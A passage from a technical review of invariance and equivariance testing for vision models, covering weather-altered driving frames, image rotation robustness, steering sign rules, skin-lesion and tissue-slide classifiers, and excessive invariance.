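The rain and fog in these tests came from Photoshop filters. *DeepRoad* criticises them as unrealistic because the fog looks like smoke over a dimmed picture and the rain is a set of lines without the blur of a wet camera. It uses a generative adversarial network instead, in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. One part of the generator reduces a sunny frame to a code for the contents of the scene, and another turns the code into a picture of the same scene in snow or rain. Training doesn't require matching photographs of the same road in different weather. The paper used 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of heavy rain from YouTube, along with Udacity's sunny videos.

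*DeepRoad* tests only weather, so it has no direct result for darkness or glare. But it tests invariance in the strict sense, because it compares the model's steering angle on each generated frame with its angle on the original. It counts how many of about 20,800 frames have angles that differ by more than a set number of degrees.

| Model | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
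|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur ranked above Rwightman in Udacity's contest, but Rwightman is far more consistent. Accuracy on sunny roads was therefore a poor predictor of consistency in this group.

Autumn's result in rain is odd because all 5,279 of its inconsistent frames differ by more than 40 degrees. If steering stops at 25 degrees on either side, as Tian and colleagues describe, the model would have to swing from nearly full left to nearly full right, or the reverse, on thousands of frames. *DeepRoad* suggests that Autumn is unstable because, unlike models with memory, it does not use earlier outputs or frames. The weather generator may also be a cause. Autumn's input is optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the picture between frames. *DeepRoad*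 generates the weather for each frame separately, so raindrops and textures can jump between frames and look like movement that no real road would produce.

### From changed angles to crashes

A changed steering angle on a recorded frame does not necessarily mean the car would drive badly. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, 2018) reports that a network with very low prediction error can drive catastrophically badly, while one with relatively high error may drive well. The car can recover from a brief error, but a small error that is always in the same direction can take it off the road.

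Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether inconsistent steering predicts crashes. They used recordings from a driving simulator with day-to-night cycles, rain, fog and snow. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, made versions of the camera frames with a slightly different background, snow or a narrower lane. The test raised an alarm when the driving model's outputs for the original and altered frames differed too much.

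Snow worked best, with alarms before 141 of 196 crashes. A comparison method based on *DeepRoad* caught 44. The snow test also raised false alarms more often, in 15% of cases without a crash, against 6.4% for the comparison method. The paper reports that 66% of the snow test's alarms were correct, against 15% for the comparison method, but this difference is misleading because the snow test was run on only 480 cases without a crash and the comparison method on 3,901. On 3,901 such cases, the snow test would have raised about 585 false alarms at the same 15% rate, and only about 19% of its alarms would have been correct.

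Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed changes such as brightening are too easy for models to ignore. They propose turning day scenes into dusk or night while keeping the road, lanes and other vehicles the same, but report no result for this test. It would be the closest of their tests to the original steering example if the model still only steers. If the model also controls speed, darkness can be a good reason for it to slow down.

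The steering model in this 2025 experiment has the same basic design as the one NVIDIA described in 2016. The error counts for Chauffeur or Autumn do not predict how changed light affects newer models that output a planned path, including those built on vision-language networks, which process pictures and text together. The test is easy to apply to these newer models, because the tester can brighten or darken the input and measure how many metres the planned path moves at each point. A tolerance in metres is also easier to justify than one in degrees, since an engineer can compare it with the lane width.

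### Signs, traffic lights and transfer between conditions

For signs and traffic lights, the output that should stay constant is a label or a detected object. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies weather and camera effects to photographs of traffic lights, looks for detection errors and uses the altered pictures to retrain the detectors. Exposure matters especially for traffic lights because the lamp is a source of light and its colour is the signal. An overexposed red lamp may keep its shape and position in the picture but lose its colour.

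At night, a road sign can look brighter while its surroundings look darker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) takes an approach that suits this case better than a brightness formula. It trains the classifier on images from learned models of natural variation, which are networks that redraw a picture as it might look under other conditions. Robey's experiments include CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic signs under difficult conditions. A learned model can brighten the sign while darkening the sky, but it can also introduce errors, as the generated rain may have done with Autumn.

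Training against one kind of change may give little protection against another. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured how a small classifier's inner layers respond to a given change in the picture, then retrained its later layers with random noise of the same pattern. Accuracy on strongly blurred pictures was 64% with noise fitted to motion blur and 30% without noise. But for most natural changes, noise fitted to a different change gave little or no benefit. The main experiments used small grey pictures of clothing, so they are only weak evidence about driving. In DeepTest's results, Rambo similarly had the fewest brightness errors of the three steering models but by far the most errors in fog.

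## Rotating the picture, the object and the camera

### How a program turns a picture

A brightness change gives pixels new values but leaves them in place, whereas a rotation moves them. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, write the movement as a matrix. For a turn by an angle θ, the matrix is

$$R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

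Rotating a picture by an angle θ about its centre moves a pixel that is u columns and v rows from the centre to the position u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ, v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ. Image rows are numbered from the top down, so a positive angle turns the picture clockwise.

Each pixel stays the same distance from the centre, and pixels near the edge move furthest. In a picture 299 pixels square, the last pixel in the middle row is 149 pixels from the centre. A 2-degree rotation moves it to u′ = 149 × 0.9994 = 148.91 and v′ = 149 × 0.0349 = 5.20, so it drops by about 5 rows and stays in nearly the same column.

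The grid has no pixel at column 148.91 and row 5.20, so programs usually work backwards. For each position in the new picture, they calculate which point of the old picture belongs there, so that every position gets exactly one value. For the last pixel in the middle row, that point is column 148.91, 5.20 rows above the middle. Suppose the fifth row above the middle is part of a white lane line with a value of 240, and the sixth is road with a value of 180. Nearest-pixel rounding uses the fifth row and gives 240. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, weighting closer ones more, and gives 0.80 × 240 + 0.20 × 180 = 228.

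Rounding keeps the original pixel values but makes straight edges jagged, while interpolation keeps edges smooth but blurs them. A "rotation by 2 degrees" therefore produces slightly different images in different programs. Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, and Pei and colleagues used rounding.

### Filling the corners

Rotating a square picture by an angle θ leaves four triangular gaps at the corners of the frame. Together they cover (s − 1)/(s + 1) of the frame, where s = sin θ + cos θ, which is 1.7% at 2 degrees, 15% at 30 degrees and 17% at 45 degrees.

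A classifier may react to whatever fills the empty triangles in the corners as well as to the rotation. Black is the simplest choice, but it adds four sharp diagonal edges that no camera would record. Reflecting the picture at its border avoids these edges. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, lay copies of the picture side by side, rotate the mosaic and cut out the middle. The corners then contain plausible colours and textures, but they may also contain part of a second copy of the object. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) blacks out everything outside a circle before any rotation, which makes the corners identical at every angle but discards about 21% of a square picture.

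Quarter turns leave no gaps in the picture, so some researchers test only those. At other angles, the border causes problems even for networks designed to ignore rotation. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) reports that boundary effects kept its model's error under rotation above zero.

### Four kinds of rotation

"Rotation" can refer to four different events, and turning a stored picture imitates only some of them.

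| What turns | Example | What happens to the background | Does a picture rotation imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored picture | Someone turns a file in an editing program | It turns too | It is one |
| An object, facing the camera throughout | A road sign slips and hangs from one bolt | It stays upright | Only for the object's own pixels |
| The camera, around its line of sight | A camera sits crooked in its mount | It turns too | Yes, except at the corners |
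| The camera or an object, in depth | A truck ahead turns into a side street | Its shape or its relation to the object changes | No |

Camera roll matches picture rotation because of how a simple camera forms an image. A point X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at u = fX/Z and v = fY/Z, where f depends on the lens. Rolling the camera multiplies (X, Y) by a rotation matrix and leaves Z unchanged, so (u, v) is multiplied by the same matrix. The only difference is that a rolled camera records real scenery in the corners of the picture.

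The match is less exact on a moving car because the car's body leans around an axis well below the windscreen. When the car leans by 2 degrees, a camera 1.2 metres above that axis also moves about 4 centimetres sideways. Robots can physically undo a rotation. In *ViT-VS* (2025), a robot compares its camera image with a target image at four quarter turns, because the features it uses are not rotation invariant, and then turns itself to the angle that fits best.

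Turning in depth mixes Z with X or Y. If a camera pans around the centre of its lens, the picture stretches and new scenery enters at one side, but no new side of any object becomes visible. If a truck turns, or the camera moves around it, points at different depths move by different amounts and surfaces that faced away come into view. A photograph of the truck's rear doors contains no pixels from its side panel, so rearranging the pixels cannot produce a side view. Even a flat sign looks about half as wide when turned 60 degrees in depth, which rotating the picture cannot reproduce because it keeps all distances the same.

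Classifiers can fail badly at unusual viewpoints. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) rendered three-dimensional models of objects from many directions and ranked each object's views by the probability the classifier gave the right label. Accuracy on the worst-ranked views was 12.0%, which doesn't indicate accuracy on an average view because these were selected as the worst. A generative model that redrew the object from other directions raised accuracy on these views to 62.0%, but such a model has to invent surfaces that the photograph didn't show. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined nine large vision models and found their features unstable at some viewpoints, including "accidental" ones that hide an object's structure, such as a painting seen almost edge-on.

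Current models are much better at detecting that an object has turned than at measuring how far. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open vision-language models correctly identified whether an object had rotated in 84.2% of cases on average. On a question about whether the turn passed 90 degrees, they averaged 37.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 93.3% for people.

### Early tests on standard networks

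Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width or height. For each picture, they combined 31 angles with 25 shifts and counted the picture as a success only if the network labelled all 775 versions correctly. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits and from 93% to 3% on small colour photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, it fell from 76% to 31%.

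They also tested rotation without shifts. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, after three kinds of training.

| Training | Upright | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 69.3% | 47.3% |
| With the worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 76.1% | 73.7% | 61.1% |

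The 31 angles include zero, so the standard network labelled 31% of the photographs correctly when upright and incorrectly at some other angle within 30 degrees. Each of those photographs violates 1-safety. The failing angles often didn't form one continuous stretch, so correct labels at 10 and 20 degrees didn't guarantee a correct one at 15.

Adding random rotations to the training hardly improved the worst case and lowered accuracy on upright pictures by ten points. Oddly, that network did better on rotated photographs than on upright ones, perhaps because nearly all its training pictures had blurred pixels and black corners. The third method worked better. At each training step, it tried ten random versions of a picture and trained on the one with the largest error.

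Losing the corners of the picture during rotation doesn't explain the failures. Engstrom and colleagues trained other networks on photographs with a wide black border, so that rotation pushed nothing out of the frame. Accuracy at the worst angle was even lower than without the border, at 23.8%, compared with 73.6% for upright pictures. The black filling could still be a cause, because the border's edges tilt with the picture and all the training pictures had level edges.

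### Newer and larger networks

Neither of the two main designs for vision networks has rotation invariance built in. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and a filter that detects horizontal edges responds less to tilted ones. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and attaches a position code to each, so the same part of the scene gets a different code after a rotation. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) identifies these codes as the reason exact invariance is hard to achieve in transformers.

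Singhal and colleagues rotated ImageNet photographs by random multiples of 45 degrees and tested three networks on them, including CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. They also tested their own remedy, FoCal, which rotates each picture to several angles, scores how typical each version looks, and passes the most typical one to the classifier.

| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
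|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 73.3% | 79.4% | 77.1% |
| Turned | 49.0% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Turned, then turned back exactly | 70.8% | 77.4% | 75.3% |
| Turned, with FoCal | 62.4% | 71.2% | 73.9% |
| Upright, with FoCal | 64.4% | 72.7% | 75.2% |

Turning a picture back by the same angle restores its orientation but not its lost corners or sharpness. For ResNet-50, those losses account for 2.5 points of the 24.3-point drop in accuracy, and the angle accounts for the rest. The true effect of rotation is slightly larger than the table shows, because one in eight of the random turns is zero degrees. Without those, ResNet-50's accuracy on turned pictures would be about 45.5%. These figures cover the full circle, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones for turns of up to 30 degrees.

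FoCal recovers much of the accuracy lost to rotation but lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on upright pictures by nearly nine points. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reduces this kind of drop by turning a picture only when a score marks it as unusual. The paper still describes pretrained vision models as often misclassifying rotated pictures.

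Larger models and more varied training data have narrowed the gap but not closed it. CLIP loses 10 points where ResNet-50 loses 24, though they differ in design as well as training data. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. When the second was the same photograph turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered yes in 99.0% of cases, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro in 85.3% and the open model Qwen3-VL-30B in 29.2%. For sketches, the figures were 84.8%, 73.2% and 5.7%.

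These scores probably understate how stable the labels are, because a model can label both pictures "dog" and still answer no when asked whether one is a rotated copy of the other. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Size alone does not seem to make a model more robust. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open vision-language models and found that robustness did not track the number of weights. Flipping a picture upside down, which equals a half turn plus a mirror image, lowered scores on one benchmark more than 39 of 42 severe distortions did. Strong darkening lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average. Some of the drop from flipping may come from correct answers being marked wrong, because the expected answers were not changed for questions about what is above or below something.

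The losses can be larger when a network has to label every pixel. In *What DINO saw* (2026), researchers rotated pictures by 90 degrees, ran them through the vision model DINOv2 and rotated its features back before using them to mark out objects. The overlap with the correct outlines fell from 0.762 to 0.456, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Shifting the pictures with wrap-around hardly changed the score (0.760), so the drop comes from the change in orientation and not simply from the new positions.

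Training on every angle helps but leaves some variation in accuracy. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) trained a network on pictures turned by up to 180 degrees either way. Its accuracy still ranged from 85.0% to 86.5% across the four quarter turns, and accuracy on upright pictures fell from 87.96% to 86.50%. A version whose layer outputs rotate with the picture scored between 88.4% and 88.6%, however much rotation its training included.

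Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that a network may give a picture the same label after a flip or rotation but base it on a different part of the picture, even an irrelevant one. They trained networks to keep using the corresponding part, which raised average accuracy on transformed ImageNet pictures by only 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another.

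### Pictures with and without a natural upright

Photographs on the internet are mostly upright, which Singhal and colleagues call "photographer's bias". For street scenes the bias is reasonable, because the sky is above the road and a camera fixed to a car rolls by only a few degrees in normal use. A network that fails on an upside-down street may still be safe in a car. Requiring a network to ignore which way is up also deprives it of useful information.

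*Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) shows how useful that information can be. It compares a standard ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with two versions that have quarter turns built into their layers. One version keeps track of the orientation until the end, and the other discards it.

| Network | Pet breeds | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.1% | 29.1% |
| Standard, trained on quarter turns | 47.0% | 16.0% |
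| Built-in turns, orientation kept | 71.4% | 57.0% |
| Built-in turns, orientation discarded | 63.8% | 48.6% |

Cats and aircraft usually appear upright in photographs, and discarding orientation lowered accuracy by about eight points on both datasets. Even training with rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered the standard network's accuracy by about two points on seven of nine datasets.

Other pictures have no natural upright. The angle of the tissue on a pathologist's slide depends on how somebody laid it on the glass, and *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Histopathology Foundation Models for Kidney Digital Pathology Images* (2026) notes that slides are rarely perfectly aligned. A doctor can photograph a mole with the camera held at any angle. Satellite pictures fit less well. Buildings and fields can face any direction, but mapmakers usually put north at the top, and shadows point away from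 the sun. For a slide or a mole, an invariance property should cover the full circle of rotations, because no angle is less natural than another.

### A melanoma classifier and rotated photographs

Young, Fernandez and colleagues tested this kind of invariance on skin photographs in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021). They trained networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The networks matched or outperformed dermatologists on the usual measures. Their training had already included rotated pictures and pictures with altered brightness and contrast.

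One test set contained photographs of 101 skin lesions that doctors at a San Francisco hospital had referred for remote diagnosis. Fourteen dermatologists also judged the photographs. The researchers set the main model to flag a lesion when it gave melanoma a probability above 20.9%, the threshold at which it was as likely to catch a melanoma as the dermatologists were. They then rotated and mirrored the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast.

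At least one of these changes moved the probability across the threshold for 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%). Across all the test sets, the share ranged from 6.5% to 22%. One melanoma that the model flagged in the original photograph fell below the threshold in a rotated copy, so a doctor who relied on the second result could have missed the cancer.

The study doesn't give a separate count for rotation, so 16 is an upper limit for rotation alone in that test set. The 15.8% comes from only 101 lesions, so the true share for similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 24%. Most changes in probability were small, with a median of 0.014. The answer changed mainly for lesions already close to the threshold, although any yes-or-no decision will have some lesions near its threshold.

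The model's answers varied even more across real photographs than across edited ones. For 79 lesions, the hospital had several photographs from the same visit, taken from different angles or distances, and the model gave inconsistent answers for 24 of them (30%). This is stronger evidence of a practical problem than the results on edited pictures, because doctors took these photographs during routine work. Averaging the model's answers over several altered copies of each picture didn't improve its ability to separate melanomas from moles.

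### Newer tests on tissue slides

In November 2026, Chen, Foit and colleagues published a larger medical test, *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, which compared nine large networks trained on tissue slides with six general-purpose ones. They cut slides into small square patches and ran each network on eight views of every patch (the four quarter turns and their mirror images). They then checked whether the label for the original view matched the label from the average of all eight.

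The two labels agreed for 97.0% of patches with the tissue networks and 91.2% with the general ones. The smallest tissue network had the lowest agreement, 91.8% on the hardest collection, while the largest averaged over 98% across four collections, so scale seems to help. But this test is more lenient than an invariance property, which would compare the original view with each of the other seven. One view may give a different label without changing the average.

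The tissue networks are more stable because they separate the labels more widely. Their inner layers do not ignore rotation, since turning a patch moved its inner representation about as much as in the general networks. If a turn changes the top label's lead by at most 2, a label that leads by 6 will hold, but one that leads by 1 may not. On the hardest collection, 9.9% of patches in the tissue networks were close enough to the boundary between two labels to be at risk of changing label, compared with 33.9% in the general networks. This stability may disappear on unfamiliar tissue, where the leads are likely to be smaller.

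Building rotation into the network avoids this dependence on the lead. Chen and colleagues included one small network with quarter turns and mirror images built in, and averaging over its eight views changed its accuracy by 0.00 points on average. *Equi-ViT* (2026) also tested other angles. On tissue pictures, a standard vision transformer averaged 83.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points across angles, while a version with rotation built in averaged 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

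For the tissue networks, rotation was a smaller problem than colour. Laboratories stain tissue to make it visible, and the shade varies. Without a step that standardises the colours, accuracy on one collection fell by 7.2 points, while averaging over eight views gained only about 0.3 points. The changed labels on patches also barely affected results for whole slides. Chen and colleagues averaged the eight views of each patch in a model that combines hundreds or thousands of patches into one diagnosis. This changed the model's score for ranking slides with cancer above slides without it by at most about 0.003, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

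## Outputs that should change with the input

Rotating a tissue slide doesn't change its diagnosis, but rotating a left arrow by 180 degrees turns it into a right arrow, so a classifier that still labels it a left arrow is wrong. For images like the arrow, a requirement has to define how the output should change.

### Equivariance and the mirrored road

Salay and Czarnecki define an equivariant of a function F as a pair of functions, g for the input and g′ for the output, such that

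$$F(g(I)) = g'(F(I)) \quad \text{for every input } I.$$

An invariant is the special case in which g′ changes nothing:

$$F(g(I)) = F(I) \quad \text{for every input } I.$$

Their example of equivariance is a program that lowers a picture's resolution. If someone turns the input by 90 degrees clockwise, the output should turn by 90 degrees clockwise too. The equation is the same as the general metamorphic relation in *DeepRoad*. For a steering model it needs a tolerance and a named set of images S, as an invariance property does:

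$$|f(g(x)) - g'(f(x))| \le t \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

Mirroring the picture is a simple example. Suppose the road bends left with a radius of 50 metres. In NVIDIA's units, where the output is 1/r and left is negative, the correct output is −0.02. Mirroring the picture makes the road bend right, so the correct output becomes +0.02. Here g mirrors the picture and g′ reverses the sign. A model that kept its output at −0.02 would drive off the road. Because the two correct outputs differ by twice the magnitude of the original, a perfect model would violate an invariance property with tolerance t on every bend where the output's magnitude is larger than t/2.

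Pei and colleagues include reflection among their twelve safety properties and test each picture mirrored left to right, top to bottom, and both ways. Across six classifiers, the average number of these three versions that changed a picture's top label ranged from 1.2 to 2.1. They marked the property as not applicable to their four steering models. Their only stated reason is that reflected images are not realistic for self-driving cars. Mirroring a road left to right also reverses the sign of the correct steering angle, which would have been reason enough to exclude the property, because their check would have counted correct steering as a violation.

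Their point about realism also limits the sign rule. Where traffic keeps right, a mirrored frame shows the car on the wrong side of the road. A model that steers back to the right is driving sensibly but breaks the rule. The rule fits best where the model only has to follow a lane, as on a one-way street.

Within that limit, the sign rule can catch errors that no invariance test can. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, work out which errors a test of this kind misses. They studied models that read numbers from charts, but the algebra carries over to steering. Let a be the correct answer and e(a) the answer the model gives. The test misses the error exactly when

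$$e(g'(a)) = g'(e(a)).$$

In an invariance test g′ does nothing, so the equation always holds and every consistent error passes. For steering, suppose the model outputs αa + β, where a is the correct angle, α scales it, and β is a constant pull to one side. On the mirrored road the model outputs −αa + β, but the sign rule requires −αa − β. These differ by 2β, so a model that always pulls 1 degree to the right shows a gap of 2 degrees. Errors in α cancel out, so a model that turns half as sharply as it should passes, as does one with α = −1, which steers the wrong way at every bend.

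Khanbayov and Kurban prove that two tests together catch every error in which a model outputs αa + β instead of the correct answer a. The first test changes the input so that the correct answer is multiplied by a known number other than 1; mirroring, for example, multiplies it by −1. The second changes the input so that a known amount δ is added to the correct answer, which produces a gap of δ(α − 1) that is zero only if α is 1. How much this matters depends on how often real errors have this form. In a sample of 200 wrong chart readings, they classified 151 by hand as having it. Nobody seems to have made the same count for steering models, but it is easy to find an input change that adds a known amount to the correct steering.

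### NVIDIA's corrected steering labels

Bojarski and colleagues needed such a change to train their steering model. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so a network trained only on their recordings would not learn to correct mistakes, and the car would slowly drift off the road. The researchers therefore added images showing the car off-centre in its lane or angled away from the direction of the road.

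The recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen, and the left and right ones supplied two real off-centre views. A program created the views from other positions, and all the changes of direction, by warping the picture from the nearest camera. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and trees but did not cause serious problems in training. The program chose the size of each change at random, with a spread twice as large as the one measured in human drivers.

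Each warped picture also got a new label, the steering that would return the car to the right position and direction in two seconds. NVIDIA kept the approach in later versions of the system, as *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) and *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describe.

Constant steering would be the wrong requirement for these pictures. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second on a straight road but points 2 degrees to the right of it. If the model keeps the wheels straight, the car moves sideways by 0.7 metres every second. After 1.4 seconds it is a metre from the centre of the lane, the distance at which NVIDIA's simulator counted a failure and handed control to a virtual human. The right requirement adds a correction h to the original output:

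$$|f(g(x)) - (f(x) + h)| \le t.$$

The correction can be small. For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, a smooth path back to the centre within 40 metres starts with the front wheels about half a degree to the left. The DeepTest tolerances were nearly 3 degrees or more, even on the stricter reading. A test that loose would pass both a model that corrects its course and one that doesn't, so the tolerance has to be well below the correction.

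People also use the word "rotation" for the effect of a slightly tilted camera, but that is a different case. The rotations in NVIDIA's training data are changes in the car's direction, while the ones Pei and colleagues tested turn the picture about its centre, as happens when a camera sits crooked in its mount. Tilting the camera this way doesn't change the car's position or direction, so the steering should stay the same, at least for as much tilt as the mount allows.

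The difficult case is a camera that has swivelled sideways in its mount. If the camera points 2 degrees to the right while the car drives straight, a single frame looks almost the same as one from a car that is itself pointing 2 degrees to the right. The correct steering differs, so a model that sees only one frame must get one of the two cases wrong. A model that sees several frames has more information, because the scenery appears to spread out from the point the car is moving towards. Otherwise, someone has to measure the camera's direction after fitting it and correct for any offset.

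### Arrows, triangles and brake lamps

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, use human judgment to define two kinds of change to an input. A nuisance change leaves the correct label the same, and a semantic change alters it. A rotation can be either, depending on the picture and the angle.

European warning signs and yield signs are both triangles with a red border, but warning signs point up and yield signs point down. Rotating one by only 60 degrees gives the outline of the other, because an equilateral triangle looks the same after every 120-degree turn. The black symbol on a warning sign distinguishes the two at close range, but a distant sign a few pixels wide may show little more than its outline.

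A label can hold for at most half the angle between two meanings.

| Pair | Turn from one to the other | Range must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 180° | 90° |
| Left arrow and straight-ahead arrow | 90° | 45° |
| Outlines of a warning sign and a yield sign | 60° | 30° |

These limits apply to perfectly upright pictures, so the safe ranges for real signs and handwriting are smaller. Engstrom and colleagues rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees, which would be enough to reach the ambiguous angle for a triangle.

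For arrows, the useful requirement is equivariance, meaning that mirroring the picture must swap the labels "left" and "right". Khanbayov and Kurban prove that testing with a swap misses some errors. A classifier that calls every left arrow "right" and every right arrow "left" passes the mirror test perfectly. If the labels include all four directions, a quarter turn would expose the error. Turning a left arrow clockwise makes it point up, and the classifier correctly says "up", but its earlier answer of "right" should have changed to "down". In Khanbayov and Kurban's test on 150 charts with six labels each, moving every label one place along in a cycle flagged 66 wrong readings, while swapping two labels flagged 8.

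A brake-lamp detector's output should change when the lamp lights up. Suppose an unlit lamp has a red value of 140 and a lit one 235. Brightening the whole picture by 100 raises the unlit lamp to 240, above the lit lamp's original value, but the car is still not braking. The bodywork around the lamp also gets brighter, so a detector can still answer correctly if it compares the lamp with the bodywork instead of relying on the lamp's brightness alone. Uniform brightening is therefore a fair test. It would be dangerous to require the same output when every pixel may change separately by up to 100, because those changes include the rise of 95 that occurs when the lamp is switched on. A detector that met this requirement would give the same answer whether or not the car was braking.

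### Steering and speed at night

A model with two outputs may need a different rule for each. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) collected thirteen rules from earlier papers and used them in a simulator to test InterFuser, a driving system with cameras and laser sensors. One rule is that the car should slow down if day changes to night. They set the threshold at a 20% drop in speed.

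Their list has no steering rule for night, but Tian and colleagues' rule about lighting supplies one. Taken together, the two require constant steering and lower speed after the same change. For rain, the list itself contains both rules, with a tolerance of one degree for the steering. Writing θ for the steering angle and v for the speed, with primes for the changed conditions, the requirement is

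$$|\theta' - \theta| \le 1^\circ \quad \text{and} \quad v' \le 0.8\,v.$$

Both halves can hold at once because, at ordinary speeds, the wheel angle for a bend depends mainly on the bend's radius. But a slower car reaches the bend later. At 15 metres per second, a car reaches a bend 150 metres ahead in 10 seconds, and after a 20% drop in speed it takes 12.5 seconds. If a tester compared the two drives second by second, the slower car would seem to steer wrongly at 10 seconds. Yousefizadeh and colleagues therefore align the recordings using dynamic time warping, which pairs moments from the two drives to minimise the total squared difference, while keeping the moments in order and limiting how far each can shift.

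The fixed 20% is harder to defend. A car crawling behind a bus has no need to slow down at nightfall, and on an unlit country road 20% may be too little. A limit based on how far ahead the car can see would make more sense. The researchers took their thresholds from earlier work and a pilot experiment, and expect experts to set them in practice. Experts who reviewed the violations judged most to be real safety risks, which suggests the rules are useful even if the numbers are rough. In a follow-up, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) look for situations in which a software update changes how badly a driving system breaks such a rule.

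### Excessive invariance

A network that has learned to ignore a change will ignore it even where it matters. Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance, which they define as the network's output staying the same when a person would change the label.

To show how far it goes, they built a classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer contains 1,000 scores, one for each label, and many other numbers that play no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first. The classifier was fairly ordinary, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet against 24.7% for ResNet-50. They also found nearly the same effect in a standard network, ResNet-152, by adjusting a picture step by step until its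 scores matched those of another.

They blame the usual training method, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. If every stop sign in the training set is red, a network can do well by checking for red and never learn the shape. Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unused numbers, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. They prove that this works under certain assumptions about how altered pictures differ from the training pictures, but those assumptions are hard to check for a real camera.

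Training for robustness can make the problem worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned handwritten digits into other digits with the smallest changes they could find. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. For each digit, a program looked for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and copied parts of it into the original. People then labelled the results, and the researchers counted a change as successful if at least about 70% of them agreed on a new label.

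The target network had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, its label was correct and would not change as long as no pixel's value changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, the program's changes altered the human label for 37% of digits, and changes made by hand did so for 88%. The guarantee held, so for many digits the network's label stayed the same and was now wrong. Its label matched the human label on 60% of the program's digits and 12% of the handmade ones, almost exactly the scores of a network that never changes its label (63% and 12%).

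A range of 0.4 is very generous, since it allows black to rise to 0.4 and white to fall to 0.6. A smaller range helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the smallest change that alters a label differs from picture to picture. If the range is small enough for the 3 that is easiest to turn into another digit, the network can still fail on larger, harmless changes to other 3s. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to label-changing edits than networks with no such training. Jacobsen (2019) had reported the same pattern in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

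One solution would be a measure of distance that always puts pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The measure would therefore require the same specification that is missing. Rotation and brightness are easier to handle because an engineer can look at a picture turned by 10 degrees and decide whether its meaning has changed.

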